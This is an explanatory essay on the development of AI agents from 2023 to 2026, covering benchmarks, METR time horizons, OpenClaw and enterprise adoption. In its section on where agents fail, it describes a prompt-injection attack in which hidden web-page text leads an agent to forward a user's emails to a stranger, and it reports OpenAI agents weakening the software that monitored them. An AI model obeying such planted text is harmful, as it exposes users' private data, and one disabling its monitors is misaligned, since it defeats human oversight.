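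Tests in 2023 had already shown that the loop AutoGPT used as a scaffold could do little for a weak model. Scaffolds still affect scores enough to confuse comparisons. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results for agents, notes that Anthropic replaced an earlier score of 79.6% for one model on a computer-use test after revising the harness. The evidence suggests that training was the main cause of the improvement in coding, that long tasks also required longer context, and that scaffolds had a smaller influence.

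### Operating a computer through the screen

A coding agent works mostly with text, but much office software has no text interface that a model can call. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate ordinary programs through the screen.

Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet saved as a PDF. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model finds the File menu in the image, works out its position in pixels, and returns a tool call:

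`{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [38, 52]}`

Ordinary software moves the pointer there, clicks, and takes a new screenshot. If the menu has opened, the model chooses the export command, types a file name, and continues until it judges the task complete. If a pop-up has covered the menu, the model can see it in the new screenshot and close it. This is the agent loop of 2023 with screenshots as the feedback. It is slow, and the model can miss a message that appears only briefly between screenshots.

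OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had trained the model behind it with reinforcement learning to use buttons, menus and text fields. Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and was meant to ask before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI built these abilities into ChatGPT that July and then closed Operator.

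The standard test of this skill is OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere published in 2024. According to Steel.dev, it has 369 tasks involving websites, desktop programs and files, some of which span several applications. The agent works on a virtual machine, and a script checks the machine's final state. For the spreadsheet, the script might check that the PDF exists and contains the right figures. The agent can therefore complete the task in any way, but the script will not detect damage that its programmer didn't think to check for.

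| Date | System | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Human baseline | 72.4% |
| April 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator model | 38.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, screenshots only | 86.0% (repaired version) |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% (repaired version) |

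The 2026 scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. They are higher than the human baseline, but the comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The baseline was set by computer science students who did not know the tasks beforehand and who took the original version of the test. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind the test, fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions, faulty checks and tasks that had broken when websites changed. Some of the students' recorded failures may therefore have been caused by faults in the test.

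Agents could already complete nearly all the old tasks, so the lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Scripts check many intermediate results, so an agent can earn partial credit, but Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if every check passes. This stricter standard is closer to what an employer needs, since a tax return with one wrong field is still wrong.

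Agents also improved at web research. In February 2025 OpenAI's Deep Research, another agent trained with reinforcement learning, answered 67.4% of GAIA questions correctly on its first attempt, compared with 4.7% for AutoGPT 15 months earlier. On the hardest level, where AutoGPT had scored zero, Deep Research scored 47.6%.

### Time horizons

Benchmarks like these lose their value once agents solve most of the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure without a fixed ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then had AI agents attempt them. For each agent they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

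p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about five doublings in 20 months.

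The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's older task set contained few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

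### What a 50% horizon means for unattended work

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks would take a person new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, not how long an agent can safely run alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success.

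Half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. With β = 1 and h = 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 7 hours, 90% at 3 hours and 99% at 16 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since METR says it would need many more tasks to measure reliability at that level.

Running the agent again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because it fails some tasks every time. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, four attempts would solve only about 65% of all tasks, compared with 94% if every task were mixed. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. A 50% success rate is therefore useful for code with good tests,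 where a failure does little harm, but dangerous for sending payments.

Success rates inside companies are lower than METR's horizons might suggest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

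Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times longer on benchmarks than on OpenAI's internal tasks. The exact ratio is doubtful, because he estimated the benchmark figure from a general capability index and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But the direction fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks. In September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is consistent with much shorter horizons in real work, since an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at most of the shorter ones that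 researchers give it.

### OpenClaw and AutoGPT

OpenClaw, the closest successor to AutoGPT, came from outside the large AI companies. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* describes how it connects a leading language model to WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services, so users can give it work by sending a message.

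| | AutoGPT, 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How work starts | The user enters a role and up to five goals | The user sends a chat message, or a timer wakes the agent |
| What it can reach | The web, files and code, through 19 commands | The user's computer, files and online services |
| Memory | Similarity search and summaries | Text files on the user's computer |
| Permission | Asks before every command by default | The user decides, with few built-in limits |
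| Model | GPT-4 | A model trained on multi-step tasks |

Both run the same basic agent loop on a hobbyist's machine. OpenClaw has a more convenient interface and much deeper access to private accounts, but these would not have made it useful with the GPT-4 of 2023, because it needed a model that could recover from a failed command.

OpenClaw attracted attention in the same way, gaining 180,000 GitHub stars within weeks, according to the networking company Cisco (2026). This time the program entered workplaces, often because employees had installed it themselves. A Cisco executive called in about 40 employees who were early users to explain how they were using it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were rushing out agents that businesses would find easier to accept.

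### Where capable agents still fail

In 2023 OpenAI warned about instructions hidden in web pages, and OpenClaw's access makes such attacks more serious. Fortune (2026) lists them, under the name "prompt injection", among the program's risks. A web page might contain instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and data. If the agent can both read and send private messages, an attacker can use it to steal them. Training can make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but limits in ordinary code, such as requiring the user's approval before any email goes to a new address, are more dependable.

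Agents also exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. In 2026 OpenAI described a series of incidents involving its own agents, including cases in which they treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. OpenAI considered excessive persistence a possible explanation but did not find it fully satisfying. Persistence would fit the way developers train agents. In the calendar example, the score depends only on the tests, so an attempt that passes by switching off a safeguard scores as high as one that leaves it on, unless someone has also written a check for that.

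The same method needs a score, so models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

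Agents also fail at some tasks that are easy to check. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A program can test much of that code automatically. Agents can also improve at tasks that rely heavily on judgement. On METR's evaluation-design task, ratings rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

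## 2024 to 2026: "agentic" as a sales term and what companies deployed

Business software companies began selling autonomous agents before the models could work alone for long. Salesforce, which makes software for managing sales and customer service, announced Agentforce on 12 September 2024, a month before Anthropic released computer use. Salesforce (2024) presented Agentforce as a suite of "autonomous AI agents" that would plan and carry out tasks without human intervention, "like a self-driving car". Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025. VentureBeat reported that Salesforce called the new kind of software "agentic systems" and described it as the "third wave" of AI, after predictive and generative models.

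Later that month, Salesforce's *The Future Is Here* (2024) announced that customers at the company's annual conference had built more than 10,000 autonomous agents. A customer could set up a ready-made agent in minutes, so the count shows how many people tried the tool rather than how much work the agents did.

Salesforce also dismissed copilots and chatbots as "now-outdated" and renamed its own assistant, Einstein Copilot, as Agentforce. Salesforce said the renamed product could now retrieve data, build a plan and act on it. But some components of the planning software were not due until February 2025, more than three months after Agentforce for service and sales went on general sale.

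### Is Agentforce an agent?

Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents depends on whether code or the model chooses the next step. To set up Agentforce, a company defines topics, writes instructions for each in ordinary language, and supplies a library of actions for the model to choose from. An action can be a "Flow", an automated sequence that the company may already have built for another purpose.

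Suppose a reader can't log in to a publisher's website. In one setup, the model has separate actions for finding the account, checking the email address and sending a reset link. It works as an agent, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. If the address on file is misspelt, it can ask the reader for the right one. In a second setup, a single Salesforce Flow performs all these steps in a fixed order. This is a routing workflow, because the model only recognises the request and starts the Flow. Salesforce charged by the conversation, from $2 each, so a customer could pay the same price for either setup.

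The publisher Wiley was one of the first customers for Salesforce's Agentforce. Its agent answered questions from an existing knowledge base, resolved problems with account access, and routed people with registration or payment problems to the right resources. Wiley reported an increase of more than 40% in resolved cases compared with its old bot, but Salesforce did not publish the starting rate. If the old bot resolved 20% of cases, a 40% increase would bring that to 28%.

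### Agent washing

Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, defined "agent washing" in a June press release as rebranding existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities". Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which repeats scripted steps in office software. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were "real".

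The press release does not list the 130 or give the criteria for choosing them. The count depends heavily on what "substantial" means. A count of vendors is also a crude measure because, as the login example shows, the same product can pass or fail depending on how the customer configures it.

Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Even if this comes true, it will be hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other new software projects. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma described most of the projects as early experiments or proofs of concept, which companies often use to decide whether to continue.

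Gartner sells advice on agentic AI, so it has reasons to encourage both interest and worry. It used the same release to promote its conferences and its report on avoiding agentic AI failure. In that release, Gartner forecast that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) forecast that up to 40% would include "task-specific agents" by 2026. The second figure is higher and applies two years earlier, so the forecasts are compatible only if "task-specific agent" is a much looser term than "agentic AI".

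Vendors in turn use Gartner's research to sell their products. The software company Hyland offers a free Gartner report on a page titled *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI*, and promotes it with the claim that 42% of organisations plan to deploy agents within a year.

### How many companies use agents

Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers and technology executives found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* calls this the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey, but gives no sample size. Other surveys produced very different figures. A Gartner (2025) survey of 360 managers responsible for business applications asked separately about agents of any kind and agents that need no human oversight. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI poised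 for progress in 2026* cites a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC and notes that the data on successful deployment conflict.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, May 2025, cited by OODA Loop | Company representatives | Had adopted agents "in some capacity" | 79% |
| Gartner, May and June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees | Piloting, deploying or already using "some form" of agent | 75% |
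| The same survey | The same 360 people | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
| Gartner, 2026 survey | Chief information officers and technology executives | Had deployed agents | 17% |

These results may be compatible. The 75% includes pilots, which the 17% presumably leaves out. The 15% includes people who were only considering full autonomy, so the share who had deployed it must have been smaller. A company testing a chatbot could count as an adopter in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two.

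*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, which suggests that developers limited how far agents could run on their own. Respondents named reliability as their main difficulty, which helps explain these limits, since errors compound over longer runs. Because the respondents worked on agents, the survey cannot show how common agents are among businesses generally.

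### What they use them for

Gartner names software engineering, customer support and operations as areas where companies are experimenting with agents. The most detailed figures are for programming. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That estimate includes code they partly wrote themselves, and Google's figure covers only one company.

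Neither figure measures how much of their work programmers had handed over to agents. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closer to measuring that in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an agent that writes all the code for a change may still need a programmer to correct its misunderstanding of the request.

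Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug new systems. Such help could be valuable even if a person steers nearly every change. But the October finding deserves more weight, because it rested on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing the success of his own products in an interview.

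Outside programming, the evidence comes mostly from companies' accounts of themselves. In Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, four companies that ranked highly for agentic AI on a Fortune list describe what they changed:

- **Kyndryl**, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company turned its attention to whole business processes.
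- **Salesforce** cut its internal effort from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products.
- **Freeport-McMoRan**, a mining company, looked for work that was high in volume, took a lot of manual effort and depended on suitable data. It chose about ten areas, including sales invoices whose prices vary with the by-products in each load of material.
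- **Adobe** rebuilt a help desk for more than 30,000 employees and looked beyond how many tickets it closed. Its managers wanted to know what people achieved with the time they saved.

Salesforce's change of course is the most telling, because two years earlier it had made the number of agents its public goal. Freeport-McMoRan has the most concrete result. In six months, its agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company reported significant savings but gave no figure. It is also unclear whether the model chooses the steps or follows a fixed sequence, so some of these "agents" may be workflows.

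Consumers got agents with wider access. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and can start these tasks without being asked. Their main competitor is Meta's Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Like AutoGPT's GitHub stars, this figure measures interest, not how many tasks the agents completed or how many people kept using them.

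### Do benchmarks mislead?

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent benchmarks rewarded the wrong things. Researchers reported accuracy but often ignored cost. On HumanEval, the set of programming exercises Ng used to argue for agentic workflows, calling a model repeatedly could match the accuracy of elaborate agents for less money. Many benchmarks also lacked properly hidden test tasks, so developers could tune an agent to the test without making it more useful.

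Later tests on open-ended work, including Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work, support the concern. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The human technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a separate test in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced.

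Low benchmark scores can mislead too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark on which the best model scored 12%. It deliberately covers demanding fields such as chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so the score is weak evidence about routine office work. The sceptics are right that a benchmark score overstates how much work an agent can take over, but agents have also improved in real use. The share of two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled during 2026, which would be surprising if the benchmark gains were only an effect of tuning.

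Companies' demonstrations are weaker evidence than either. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned Google's claim and argued for independent evaluation.

### Are reliable agents a decade away?

Karpathy gave the best-known estimate in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used coding agents and found them impressive, but he expected it to take about a decade to solve the problems that kept agents from working like employees. Agents would need to operate a computer well and remember what people taught them, among other things. He also argued, from his experience with self-driving cars at Tesla, that each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work.

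METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long a nine might take. With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, an agent succeeds on 77% of eight-hour tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the agent's progress on eight-hour tasks would look like this:

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon required | Time from November 2026 |
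|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 hours | 5 months |
| 99% | 792 hours | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 7,992 hours | 30 months |

Each extra nine of reliability takes about the same time, as Karpathy argued, but that time is roughly a year. The calculation extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured, and it uses tasks with checkable answers. Agents start from a lower level on real work. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, which corresponds to a horizon of about three hours if a typical task takes six. Starting there would add only about 11 months at the same doubling rate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the trend will continue and whether it extends to messy work, where an agent must learn a company's habits and notice mistakes that no test will catch. Karpathy's estimate could still prove right for that kind of work, but a decade looks long for well-specified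 software tasks.

### Are the returns poor?

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that few companies that had deployed agents had earned a return on them. That autumn, Gartner (2025) also found that 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Yet 89% of those piloting or implementing agents expected significant benefits.

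Costs can also be high. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers at a company trying to automate research were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. This is an extreme case, and it doesn't show whether the spending brought a return.

The 2025 results may reflect weaker models and badly chosen projects. Verma thought many of the projects did not need agents at all. Kyndryl and Salesforce changed how they chose projects after disappointing starts, and Freeport-McMoRan reported savings from a narrow project. But Fortune selected its four companies for their success with AI, and two of them sell agents. Their accounts show that some deployments pay off, but not that most do. To find out whether most do, companies would need to publish costs and savings for their failed projects as well as their successful ones.

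### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will be transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues gave the example that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They argue that this should lead people to ask how to make trials faster, not to dismiss the technology.

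Surveys of companies fit this view. Lazzaro cites an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 74% of leaders expected nearly half of their business processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared. In Gartner's marketing survey, half of the leaders lacked the technical systems and data they needed.

Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with the belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. A more modest objection, which does not assume superintelligence, is that better agents can be easier and cheaper to adopt. Gartner warned in 2025 that connecting agents to old software was complex and expensive, but an agent that can use a screen needs no special connection. Employees also installed OpenClaw without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. These routes work best for tasks that one person controls,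 and help less when a process crosses departments or the law requires a named person to approve the result.

Google DeepMind's 88% could support either side. If programmers step in because the agents make mistakes, the figure should fall quickly as models improve. But it could stay high however good the models become if programmers step in because someone must decide what to build and take responsibility for it.
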